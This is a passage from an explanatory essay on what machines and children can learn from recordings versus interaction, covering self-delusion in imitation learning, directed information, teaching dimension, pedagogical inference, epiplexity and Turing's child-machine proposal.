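P(prize in box 1 | expert opens box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

It therefore predicts that the expert will find the prize, and it is right.

When the model takes the expert's place, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, the same calculation gives a probability of 1 that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one, and half the time the box it picks contains a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this unfounded certainty self-delusion.

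The correct method is to treat the model's choice as an intervention, an act that someone imposes from outside, written do(…). The model chose without knowing where the prize was, so its choice provides no evidence about the location. Both locations keep their probability of one half, and

P(prize | do(open box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

The location of the prize is a hidden confounder, a variable that affects both which box the expert opens and what the expert finds. In the records, opening a box always leads to a prize, but only because the expert knew which box to open.

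The same thing could happen with teasing. Suppose a boy teases his uncle only when he knows the uncle is in a good mood, and the uncle always laughs. In recordings that don't reveal the uncle's mood, a laugh follows every tease. A machine that learned from these recordings and then teased the uncle on a random day would predict a laugh even if he was in a bad mood.

A larger or more varied set of records doesn't solve the problem. If the expert in the puzzle opened the wrong box one time in ten, the records would eventually include every combination of box and contents. The model would predict a 90 per cent chance of a prize after its own random choice, when the true chance is still 50 per cent. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that even a dataset of every possible sequence would not be enough, because the hidden variable influenced how often each sequence occurred.

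The error can build up when a model makes many choices in a row. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five levers, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A model that knew these rates, but not which lever was best, imitated the expert for 20 rounds. When it treated its own earlier pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs, pulling it 19 times in one of them. When it treated them as interventions, it tried more levers and favoured the best one by the end of all three runs.

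The payouts didn't correct the model because it treated its own pulls as stronger evidence than the payouts. If an expert pulls lever 3, the odds that lever 3 is the best one, compared with lever 1, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the pull then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25, or 3. A model that mistakes its own pull for an expert's multiplies the odds by 6 and divides them by 3, so its odds on lever 3 double each time it pulls lever 3 and gets nothing.

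### What removes the delusion

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method called counterfactual teaching. The model predicts what the expert would do, then makes its own choice, which becomes part of the history. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done at that point, and training raises the probability the model gives to that action. Because the model's own choices were uninformed, they don't help it predict the expert's answers, so it learns not to treat them as evidence about the hidden fact. It still learns from what happens after each choice.

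This method depends on contingent responses, because the expert has to respond to situations the model creates, which a recording can't do. If the model opens a different box from the recorded expert, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with the model's choice doesn't help, because the prize may have been somewhere else when it was made. Ortega and colleagues described learning to act from recordings alone as an open problem, and argued that a solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

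However, the problem disappears if the recording shows what the expert knew. A model given the prize's location gets the same answer from both calculations. The problem also shrinks if other observations reveal the hidden fact, as the uncle's face might reveal his mood. A recording of everything a child saw and heard would include most of what the child relied on, so self-delusion is a weaker objection to learning from such a recording than to learning from ordinary text. The recording would mostly leave out things inside the child, such as tiredness or a stomach ache. These would mislead a machine about the results of its own actions only if they affected both what the child did and what happened next.

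### Language models that read their own words

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including the words it has already written. The people who wrote its training text often knew things that they didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that can't determine who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In its training text, people who named an author usually knew the answer, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeat the claim with more confidence.

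Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions and their results can remove such delusions without an expert. In the puzzle, a model that opened many boxes at random would find frogs in half of them, and further training on those results would bring its prediction down to 50 per cent. They prove that repeated retraining works in an idealised setting and demonstrate it with small models on simple games. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a chatbot using people's judgements of its answers, may improve chatbots partly in this way.

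But the retraining has to include the results. Ortega and colleagues warn that training a model on its own text, collected in a web corpus, only confirms the model's delusions. Retraining a model on its own claim about Maxwell gives it no new information about who wrote the paper, but including a reader's reply that the author was someone else does.

Retraining also corrects an error that occurs when the people in a recording are less capable than the machine. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. A model trained to copy the random players who won starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, because only a quarter of the random players who started with a diamond went on to win. But the model would win every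 time it started with a diamond, because it would copy the winners and choose two more. If it repeatedly learns from its own wins, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. A machine that learned only from recordings of children could likewise avoid things that it would handle better than they did.

Experiments with language models have found a related effect. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. They also replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen proportion of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models became at turn 100, and using a larger model did not fix this. Thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer,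 were not affected by earlier mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) restates these findings and cites evidence that models that go wrong in a conversation do not recover.

This is not quite self-delusion, because the models could see the whole list and nothing about the task was hidden. They may have treated the mistakes as a sign of a careless writer and continued in the same way. The success of thinking models fits the argument of Douglas and colleagues, since these models typically learn from their own attempts at problems. But they may do better simply because they work out each step afresh.

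Self-delusion therefore applies most directly to a model that has only learned to predict other people's text. It should matter less for models with a lot of further training on their own actions, at least in areas like programming, where a test can show whether an action worked. Jokes have no such test, so training a model on its own jokes provides no evidence about which ones go too far unless people react to them or something else substitutes for their reactions.

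### Which way the information flows

In the puzzle, the location of the prize influences the expert's choice but not the model's. Mutual information can't show the direction of an influence, because the information X provides about Y always equals the information Y provides about X. Directed information separates the two directions. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the idea to Hans Marko, who developed it in the 1960s and applied it to the behaviour of two monkeys towards each other. James Massey gave it its present form in 1990:

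I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ I(Xᵗ; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹), summed over turns t = 1 to n.

Here Xᵗ is everything X has done up to and including turn t, Yₜ is what Y does at turn t, and Yᵗ⁻¹ is everything Y did before that. Each term is the number of bits that X's behaviour so far provides about Y's act at turn t, beyond what Y's earlier acts already provided.

Suppose a child and a parent take two turns each, starting with the child, and say "ba" or "da" on each turn. Sounds that don't copy anything are random, with both options equally likely. The table shows three ways the exchange could go, with amounts in bits.

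| Who copies | Mutual information | Child to parent | Parent to child |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's first reply copies the child's first sound | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The child's second sound copies the parent's first reply | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both of the above | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first exchange, the child's first sound provides 1 bit about the parent's first reply, and nothing provides information about the second reply. The total from parent to child is zero, because the calculation counts only what the parent said before each of the child's sounds, and the parent's first reply provides no information about the child's second sound. In the second exchange, the parent's reply provides 1 bit about what the child says next, and no information flows from child to parent. Mutual information is 1 bit in both exchanges, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

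When the reverse direction counts only earlier turns in this way, the two directed amounts add up to the mutual information. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) points out that mutual information therefore overestimates the flow in one direction when there is feedback in the other. But directed information can miss an influence. In the third exchange, the child copies the parent's reply, which was itself a copy of the child's first sound. Anyone who heard that first sound could already predict the child's second, so the parent's reply adds no information about it.

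Directed information also measures the size of the mistake in the puzzle. *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus* (Raginsky, 2011) connected it to computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of interventions. Tsur and colleagues explain that the average gap between observing one side's acts and imposing them equals the directed information coming back from the other side. In the second exchange, someone who hears the child's second sound gains 1 bit about what the parent said just before it, but someone who makes the child say "ba" gains none. This 1-bit gap equals the directed information from parent to child. Similarly, the expert's choice of box carries 1 bit about where the prize is. A model that treats its own random choice in the same way overestimates its information about the prize by 1 bit.

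The directed information from a machine to the people in a recording is zero, as it is from an infant watching a replay. But this doesn't limit how much information about a culture the recording contains. The people in it may have influenced one another, and a viewer can learn from how they did so.

### Watching an expert correct a novice

Children can learn from interactions they only watch, but this ability develops later than learning from someone who addresses them. According to *Third-party imitation is not restricted to humans*, from their first year children imitate an adult who demonstrates something to them, but they learn to imitate what they have seen two other people do together only towards the end of their second year. Watching other people can also teach a child how to behave in such an interaction, including which norms apply.

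Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, tested what a machine can learn from recorded interaction. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated journeys across a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of which carried a penalty for entering. In one kind of dataset, an expert always took the best route. In the other, a novice began the journey, knowing the destination but not which squares carried a penalty. If the novice was in a penalized area for two moves in a row, the expert took over and finished the journey. Each model learned from 100,000 journeys.

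The researchers then tested the models on three kinds of new journey. When the novice's usual route was safe, both kinds of model generally did well. When that route crossed costly squares, models trained on the expert alone generally avoided them, but models trained on interaction did not. When a journey began on a costly square, models trained on the expert alone failed to produce even a valid path. Models trained on interaction found the best path for some of these journeys and a valid path for more of them, although none of the journeys in their training data had started on a costly square.

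Yu and colleagues describe the interaction models as more robust, but the models were better only at getting out of trouble. Their training data contained many examples of the expert rescuing the novice, and just as many of the novice getting into trouble. Nothing in the raw sequence of moves marked which behaviour to copy.

In a second study, the researchers therefore labelled each move as the novice's or the expert's. Only 500 of the 100,000 journeys in one dataset came from an expert acting alone. Without labels, models trained on this dataset almost never found the best route when the novice's route was costly. When the data was labelled and the prompt included the expert's label, they found it about 30 per cent of the time. In the unlabelled datasets, the success rate was proportional to the share of journeys by an expert alone, so the labels let models learn much more from a few good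 examples.

Models trained with labels on every journey failed completely when the prompt didn't include the expert's label. Removing some labels from the training data made the models less dependent on that label. Yu and colleagues also compared interaction with recordings in which the novice was never corrected. When at most 5 per cent of journeys came from an expert alone, the models learned more from interaction. Interaction journeys were slightly longer on average, but the advantage remained when the researchers made the total amount of data equal in a further test with 500 expert journeys.

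These results show that a machine can learn from a static corpus how to recover from mistakes, as long as somebody in the corpus made similar ones. A recording in which a child teases too hard and a parent steps in contains information that a recording of perfectly behaved children would lack. Ordinary text has no labels for novice and expert, but a model might infer them from a reader's correction or a parent's tone.

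The experiment also avoids the problem of the prize and the frog. Each model learned a single grid whose penalty squares never moved, so it could in principle learn from the journeys everything the expert knew. If the penalty squares moved every time and only the expert could see them, the expert's label might make a model act confidently without the knowledge behind the expert's success.

### Agents that learn a route and remember it

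An earlier project at Google DeepMind put the learner into the same world as the expert. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, trained agents in a simulated landscape containing several coloured spheres. An agent gained a point for entering the next sphere in a secret order and lost one for entering a wrong sphere. The order and positions changed every time. With five spheres, an agent that picked an order at random had a 1 in 12 chance of being right, because the correct order worked in either direction.

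During training, a programmed expert that knew the order was sometimes present and sometimes absent. The researchers measured learning from the expert with the score

CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E.

E is the expert's score. The other three terms are the agent's scores when the expert stays throughout, is never there, or leaves halfway. On this measure, an agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets the route as soon as the expert leaves gets 0.75, and one that follows perfectly and remembers the route gets 1.

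In a simple version of the task, the agents first learned to move around, then to follow the expert, and then to remember the route after the expert had left. With more training, they no longer needed the expert. They tried visiting the spheres in different orders, used the results to work out the correct one, and then followed it more efficiently than the expert did. Agents trained without an expert never reached this stage and learned to avoid the spheres altogether.

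Agents also failed if they lacked a memory or a training signal that made them predict the expert's position. If the expert was present throughout training, the agents followed it but stopped scoring soon after it left. The expert's absences forced the agents to remember, much as a child has to manage alone when a parent leaves the room. For more complicated landscapes, the researchers also had to increase the difficulty gradually.

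The correct order worked in both directions, so Bhoopchand and colleagues could test whether the agent's information came from the expert by checking which direction it took. Over 1,000 trials, every complete circuit the agent made went in the direction the expert had shown. But the agent also copied an expert that demonstrated a wrong route, and kept following that route after the expert had gone, even though it was losing points. The researchers attribute this to training with experts that were almost always right, and suggest including unreliable ones as well.

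They also acknowledge that they tested the agent with only one human demonstrator, a member of their own team. They can't tell whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only the path it had travelled. Moving the spheres when the expert left would have shown which.

Yu and colleagues' later models learned their routes during training. The DeepMind agents instead learned how to learn from an expert, and could then pick up an unfamiliar route from a demonstration without further training. They also experienced the results of their own choices, which gave them the kind of evidence that corrects self-delusion. But this evidence came from the points they gained and lost. The expert didn't need to correct them or adapt to their mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of a teacher who responds.

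### Replies from a simulated teacher

Existing recordings do lack people's responses to the mistakes that a particular machine would make. This is a much weaker claim than saying that recordings lack what children learn, because a model might predict the missing responses, as the reward models did for one feature of parents' reactions. A more complete model of a parent could answer in words, frown at a joke that isn't in the corpus, and respond differently if the joke is repeated.

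Such a model could provide the counterfactual teaching that a recording can't. Because the simulator of a household sets the uncle's mood, it can leave that mood out of what the learner sees, let the learner tease him on a bad day, and then show what someone who knew his mood would have done. The designers would first have to realise that the uncle's mood matters, which is the kind of assumption about hidden variables that Ortega and colleagues thought a solution would need.

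What a machine can learn from the simulation also depends on the corpus. Suppose half of all families allow teasing about clothes, and a machine is about to join a family that doesn't appear in the corpus. A simulated parent's laugh or frown would provide no information about that family, while a single frown from the real parent could provide up to 1 bit. For a norm that nearly all families share, the simulated response would usually be right, so a machine could practise such norms with a simulated teacher. It would need real people mainly for norms that differ between families or have changed since the recordings were made.

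Like those reward models, a simulated teacher would be least reliable for acts unlike any in the corpus. Its designers could check it by showing such acts to real parents and comparing their reactions with the simulated teacher's.

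## Measures of information that depend on the learner

Parents react to what a child does, but they also choose what to show the child, and that choice can contain most of the information in a lesson. Suppose a family ranks 1,000 teasing remarks from mildest to harshest, and only those up to some point in the ranking are acceptable. A child who knows the ranking still has to find that point. If it is equally likely to be in any of 999 places, finding it takes log₂(999), or about 10 bits of information.

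| How the child learns | Places still possible after 10 examples | Examples needed to be certain |
|---|---|---|
| Hears random remarks and whether each is acceptable | about 170 on average | about 1,500 on average |
| Asks about remarks of the child's own choice | 1 | 10 |
| Gets two remarks that a teacher has chosen | 1 | 2 |

With random remarks, the child can be certain only after hearing both the harshest acceptable remark and the mildest unacceptable one. On average it takes 500 draws to hear one of them and another 1,000 to hear the other. A child who can ask questions starts in the middle of the ranking, and each answer halves the number of possibilities. A teacher who knows the rule shows the child the two remarks on either side of the boundary. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses a similar problem to argue that teaching needs a theory of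 its own. In that problem, the error after n examples shrinks roughly as 1/n if the examples are random and as 1/2ⁿ if the learner chooses them, while a teacher needs only two examples.

On average, two yes-or-no labels can carry at most 2 bits, so most of the 10 bits must come from the teacher's choice of remarks. If someone picked remarks 412 and 413 at random, the chance that the boundary lay between them would be 1 in 999. A child who thought the choice was random would still learn the rule, but only by luck, whereas a teacher who knows the rule can choose the two remarks on either side of the boundary every time.

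This kind of teaching doesn't require interaction, because the teacher could write the two remarks in a letter and a static corpus could contain that letter. A learner who asks questions needs someone to answer them, unless the corpus already lists the label of every remark.

### Teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs. A rule labels every item "yes" or "no", and C is the set of rules that might be the right one. A teaching sequence for a rule c is a list of labelled examples that fits c and no other rule in C. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest such list for whichever rule is hardest to teach:

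TD(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

For the ranked remarks, the number of examples needed is 2. If the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which remark 412 means "the boundary comes after 412", one example would always be enough. Goldman and Kearns exclude such codes by requiring that the lesson work for any learner whose answer fits the labels.

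Some simple rules are very hard to teach this way. Suppose a household forbids either one topic out of 1,000 or none at all. One example is enough to teach which topic is forbidden, but teaching that nothing is forbidden takes all 1,000, because each permitted topic rules out only one alternative. If the learner already knows that some topic is forbidden, the teaching dimension falls from 1,000 to 1.

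Learning this approximately from random examples is easy, because a child who assumes that nothing is forbidden is wrong about at most one topic. The usual measure of how many random examples a learner needs is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of items that the rules can label in every possible way. For this household it is 1. Goldman and Kearns also construct the opposite case, a set of 1,024 rules whose Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is 10 but whose teaching dimension is 1, because each rule accepts one item that no other rule accepts.

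Parents can simply tell a child that no topic is off limits, but teaching dimension counts only examples. In *A Computational Model of Teaching*, Jackson and Tomkins let the teacher also state a limited amount of "trusted information" directly, and they limit the computing power of both teacher and learner. According to Goldman and Kearns, the teacher in this model can tailor the examples to a particular learner, but the examples must still rule out every rule except the right one.

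### Learning from someone who is trying to teach

A learner who knows that the examples come from a helpful teacher can conclude more from them than their labels imply. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this pedagogical inference with two equations. The teacher tends to choose data d that make the learner believe the right hypothesis h:

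P_teacher(d|h) ∝ P_learner(h|d)^α.

The learner then applies Bayes' rule, knowing that the teacher chooses in this way:

P_learner(h|d) = P_teacher(d|h) · P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d|h′) · P(h′), summed over all hypotheses h′.

If α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit, and the higher α is, the more strongly the teacher prefers the most helpful ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. Since each equation depends on the other, they start from random examples and repeat the two steps until the probabilities stop changing.

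Suppose a family allows teasing either about food only or about both food and clothes, and the two rules are equally likely. An aunt shows a child one acceptable joke, which is about food. If the child assumes she picked at random from the permitted topics, the child should give the food-only rule a probability of 67 per cent. But an aunt who wanted to teach the food-and-clothes rule would do better to joke about clothes, because that would rule out the food-only rule. With α = 1, she would choose clothes three times out of four, and a child who takes this into account should raise the probability of the food-only rule to 80 per cent. Further rounds of this reasoning raise it to 86 per cent, then 89, and eventually close to 100, so the child can infer that teasing about clothes is not allowed even though nobody has mentioned clothes. The joke gives the child 0.08 bits about the rule if the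 child assumes a random choice, and close to one bit after many rounds of reasoning.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with 73 students, using rectangles hidden on a screen. Eighteen of them first acted as teachers, who saw a rectangle and chose two points to help someone else find it. Allowing for the size of each region, 87 per cent of the points they chose inside the rectangle were in its corners. Of the points they chose outside it, 97 per cent were in the band closest to its edge.

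Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the inside points near the corners. Students who picked the points themselves, and found out only whether each was inside, did not. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that belief, because the two groups also saw different points. Belief alone may still have produced the difference, since no teacher was present in either case.

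According to Shafto and colleagues, identifying a rectangle with complete certainty takes six examples, four just outside its edges and two inside at opposite corners. A learner who trusts the teacher can draw a strong conclusion from the two corners alone. This trust is somewhat like the codes that Goldman and Kearns exclude, except that the teacher and learner don't have to agree on it in advance.

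Trust can also mislead. If the aunt was joking, 2/3 was the right probability. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy in one place while calling ten-month-old infants by name and making eye contact. When the adult then hid it somewhere else in plain view, the infants often kept searching in the first place. They made this mistake less often if the adult had not given those signals. One explanation is that the signals led them to learn a general rule about where toys belong. Preschoolers also explore a toy less after a knowledgeable adult demonstrates it, presumably because they conclude there is nothing more to find.

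Clear cases are sometimes better examples than cases at the boundary. People chose clear cases when they had to teach categories whose members were easy to confuse. Shafto and colleagues' model also selects clear cases if the learner may misperceive an example. A parent would be wise to use clear cases to teach a child about teasing, since the child may misjudge how harsh a remark is.

Machines can also use a teacher's choices. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings of text, by giving examples that matched and examples that didn't. The helpful examples came in clusters, and their order also carried information. A proof of concept successfully added reasoning about teaching to an existing learning algorithm. So a static corpus can preserve the information in a teacher's choices, provided the machine can tell which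 examples someone chose in order to teach. Otherwise the machine will get 0.08 bits from the aunt's joke where a child gets 1, or will be certain when it shouldn't be.

### Three results that limited computing power overturns

Teaching dimension and pedagogical inference, at least in their basic forms, describe learners who can check every example against every possible rule. Neither children nor neural networks can do this. Finzi and colleagues discuss three results that hold for an observer with unlimited computing power but seem to contradict experience.

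By standard measures of information, a fixed procedure cannot add information to its input. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. Neural networks had to predict the row 48 steps later. They learned rule 15 almost immediately but made no progress with rule 30, because they could not distinguish the result from random. With rule 54 they kept improving, because the rule produces moving patterns that a network can learn to recognise. Equally short rules can therefore give a limited learner very different amounts to learn.

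The second result is that learning X and then Y gives as much information as learning Y and then X. But multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 is easy, while finding those two factors from 8,633 takes longer. With primes hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still easy but finding the factors is practically impossible.

The third is that a model trained to predict data can at best reproduce the process that generated them. Finzi and colleagues answer with an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A detective novelist can choose the murderer before planting the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason backwards from them. Similarly, a parent who frowns at a broken rule already knows the rule, while the child has to work it out from the frowns. The child may need a method of inference that the parent never used or demonstrated.

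An experiment with random sequences of eight symbols supports this. A table of probabilities determined which symbol was likely to come next, and the researchers hid part of the table from the network. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence so far, although the program that produced the sequences contained no such method. The network acquired more structure when it had part of the table than when it had all or none of it.

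### Defining and estimating epiplexity

To define epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure mentioned in the opening section, consider every program P that can calculate the probabilities of the data X, and generate similar data, within a time limit T. Among them, P* is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

|P| is the length of the program in bits. The second term is the average number of bits it takes to specify the data for someone who already has the program. The epiplexity S and the time-bounded entropy H are the two parts of this minimum:

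S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

A long series of coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that repeats "01" has very little of either.

For a case in between, suppose a child wants to predict whether a schoolmate's teasing is friendly. The table compares three programs, with invented lengths and all figures in bits. (Since the programs can observe the schoolmate, this is strictly the conditional version of the measure.)

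| Program | Length | Total for 10,000 teases | Total for 100,000 teases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats friendly and hostile as equally likely | 20 | 20 + 10,000 = 10,020 | 20 + 100,000 = 100,020 |
| Uses the smile | 500 | 500 + 4,700 = 5,200 | 500 + 47,000 = 47,500 |
| Uses the smile, the voice and past behaviour | 3,000 | 3,000 + 3,000 = 6,000 | 3,000 + 30,000 = 33,000 |

With 10,000 teases, the program that uses only the smile gives the shortest total, so the epiplexity is 500 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 4,700 bits. With 100,000 teases, the longer program gives the shortest total, and the epiplexity rises to 3,000 bits. If the longer program exceeds the time limit, the epiplexity stays at 500 bits however many teases the child sees.

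Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate uses the loss, the number of bits a network needs to encode each new piece of data:

S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ)], summed over the training data.

Zᵢ is the next piece of training data, Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on Zᵢ, and P_M is the network after training. On a graph of the loss, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. Random data leave the loss flat, and very simple data make it fall at once, so both produce a small area.

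This estimate relies on a heuristic argument. In a more rigorous method, a student network learns from examples that a teacher network generates, and the researchers add up how much the two networks' predictions differ at each step. The rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long as the simpler one. The simpler estimate is usually several times higher, but the two methods tend to rank datasets in a similar order.

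### The same chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of data order using records of games from Lichess, an online chess site. One version listed a game's moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first. Anyone who follows the moves can work out where the pieces end up, but finding moves that lead to a given position is harder.

The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and were trained on about 5 billion characters of text. When the position came first, the games were harder to predict (higher time-bounded entropy), but the networks extracted more structure from them (higher epiplexity). The difference disappeared when the networks had little computing power, perhaps because they learned only superficial patterns in either order.

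The researchers then trained networks with 10 million parameters on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples. The original order made no difference to accuracy on chess puzzles with a difficulty rating above 2,000. But networks that had originally seen the position first were significantly more accurate on the other task, which was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much.

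Finzi and colleagues conclude that the harder order forced these networks to develop a better understanding of the board. A simpler explanation for part of the gain may be that the input in the sorting task began with a position, and only these networks had been trained on sequences that began with one. They had no advantage on the puzzles, which consisted of moves.

### Help that adds no Shannon information

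A helper can also save a learner work without adding information or greatly reducing the number of examples needed. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches, some of which are connected to it. Flipping a connected switch always changes whether the lamp is on, and the lamp is off when every switch is down. Finding out which switches are connected takes 20 bits. A child who sees random combinations of switches needs about 22 on average before only one answer is possible, and then has to solve 20 equations together to find it. If a parent flips one switch at a time, the child still needs 20 examples, but can tell immediately from each one whether that switch is connected.

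The difference in memory is also large. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof by Ran Raz that learning from the random combinations requires either memory that grows with the square of the number of switches or a number of examples that grows exponentially. With the parent's help, the child needs to remember only 1 bit per switch. Finzi and colleagues also describe an argument by Achille and Soatto that past data can be valuable mainly because they reduce the time needed to solve new problems, not because they reduce uncertainty.

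Usable information, which Yilun Xu and others proposed in 2020, puts a number on this kind of help. It replaces ordinary entropy with V-entropy, the smallest average number of bits that any model in a chosen family V needs to specify the answer:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[log₂ 1/f(Y|X)].

The usable information in an observation X is the amount by which it lowers the V-entropy of Y. Suppose an aunt's teasing about food is friendly at home and hostile in front of guests, while her teasing about clothes is the reverse. All four combinations of topic and setting are equally common. A child who uses both the topic and the setting gets 1 bit of usable information about whether the teasing is friendly or hostile. A child who can use only one of them gets none, because friendly and hostile teasing are equally likely for each topic and in each setting.

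If an older sister then whispers "she's joking", the child gets 1 usable bit. By Shannon's measure, the sister adds no information, because the topic and the setting already determined the answer. The data-processing inequality still holds for Shannon information, but not for the information this child can use.

A recording could include the sister's whisper, which would help any child who had the same difficulty. But a child who already understood the aunt wouldn't need it, and one who didn't know the word "joking" would need something else. To choose the right help, the sister has to notice what this particular child has missed. Interaction can therefore help a child learn even when the recording contains all the Shannon information about the aunt.

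The chess experiment suggests the opposite, since the networks extracted more structure from the harder order. Parents may face a similar choice between telling a child the answer, which saves work, and letting the child work it out, which may teach a method that also helps with other people's teasing. Neither epiplexity nor usable information can determine which is better for a given child.

Finzi and colleagues have two objections to V-entropy. First, it limits the time a model takes to make a prediction but not the time it takes to find that model, so the best model in V may be one that nobody could train in practice. Second, it measures only the remaining uncertainty and doesn't separately count the structure a learner has acquired. Finzi and colleagues are comparing a rival measure with their own, but the first objection matters for children. An infant's brain may be able to run a very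 good method for reading faces long before the infant has had a chance to learn it.

### When the data depend on the learner

Epiplexity is defined for data with a fixed probability distribution. In a conversation, what the parent says depends on what the child does, so a child who learns to behave differently also changes the data. The definition cannot represent this. Conditional epiplexity can measure how much structure is in a parent's replies to a child's acts, but only if the mix of acts is fixed in advance. Directed information separates the parent's influence on the child from the child's influence on the parent, but like Shannon's measures, it ignores the limits on what a learner can compute.

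The more rigorous estimate does include a teacher that adapts. If the student network falls too far behind, the researchers pause the teacher's own training until the student catches up. The pause is meant to keep the description of the student short. It doesn't change the dataset being measured, so it can't show how much a child gains from a parent who waits.

Epiplexity also depends on what the learner already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to financial markets and points out that a simulator's output can teach a model a lot if the model has to discover how the simulator works. If the model already has the simulator's code, the output's epiplexity can fall sharply. A child likewise has much less to discover from examples of acceptable teasing once a parent has explained the rule. Innate knowledge could have the same effect, so a corpus may have a different epiplexity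 for a child than for a machine.

Higher epiplexity doesn't always mean deeper understanding. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with limited computing power learned more and more about the moving patterns. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, networks that worked through 16 intermediate stages did better. They had probably found the short rule behind the patterns, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

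Estimates also vary with how the data are encoded. Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in text, less in chess games and the least in small greyscale images, where more than 99 per cent of the information was unpredictable detail. Using published results on larger models, they calculated that encoding images in units larger than pixels raises their epiplexity significantly. They also estimated that video has less epiplexity than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar. A child watching people doesn't have to predict every pixel, so the estimate for video doesn't imply that the child learns little. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates also depend on the type of network and its training settings, but they expect large differences between datasets to remain.

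Finally, epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its value. Finzi and colleagues say that what a model learns from data with high epiplexity may be irrelevant to a particular task. A family with an elaborate seating plan for dinner could provide more epiplexity than one whose only rule is to stop teasing when someone is upset.

Researchers could still use the estimate from the loss curve to study interaction in machines. They could adapt the comparison suggested for infants between a live link and its replay. One network would talk to a partner, and a second, starting from different random weights, would train on the replay. Comparing the areas under their loss curves would show whether replies to its own mistakes had helped the first network extract more structure. Researchers could then test whether that structure was useful by comparing the two networks' scores on the same new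 conversations.

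## Proposals to give a machine human values by raising it like a child

The idea of raising a machine like a child is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a written conversation, and guessed that it would need no more than about a billion bits of storage. At his own rate of 1,000 digits of program a day, sixty people could write that much in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He suggested a quicker method: writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

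Turing described an adult mind as the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He compared the initial state to a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, and hoped that this would make it easy to program. An experimenter would teach one version of the child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. If Zador is right that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on the brain's wiring rules, a newborn's brain has much more built in than Turing's comparison suggests.

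Turing also pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by asking yes-or-no questions, and gets a blow for every "no". At Zheng and Meister's 5 bits a word, a poem of 250 words would take about 1,250 questions, and about 625 blows if half the answers were "no". Turing concluded that the machine also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give orders. He took the education of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that almost any channel works if teacher and pupil can both use it.

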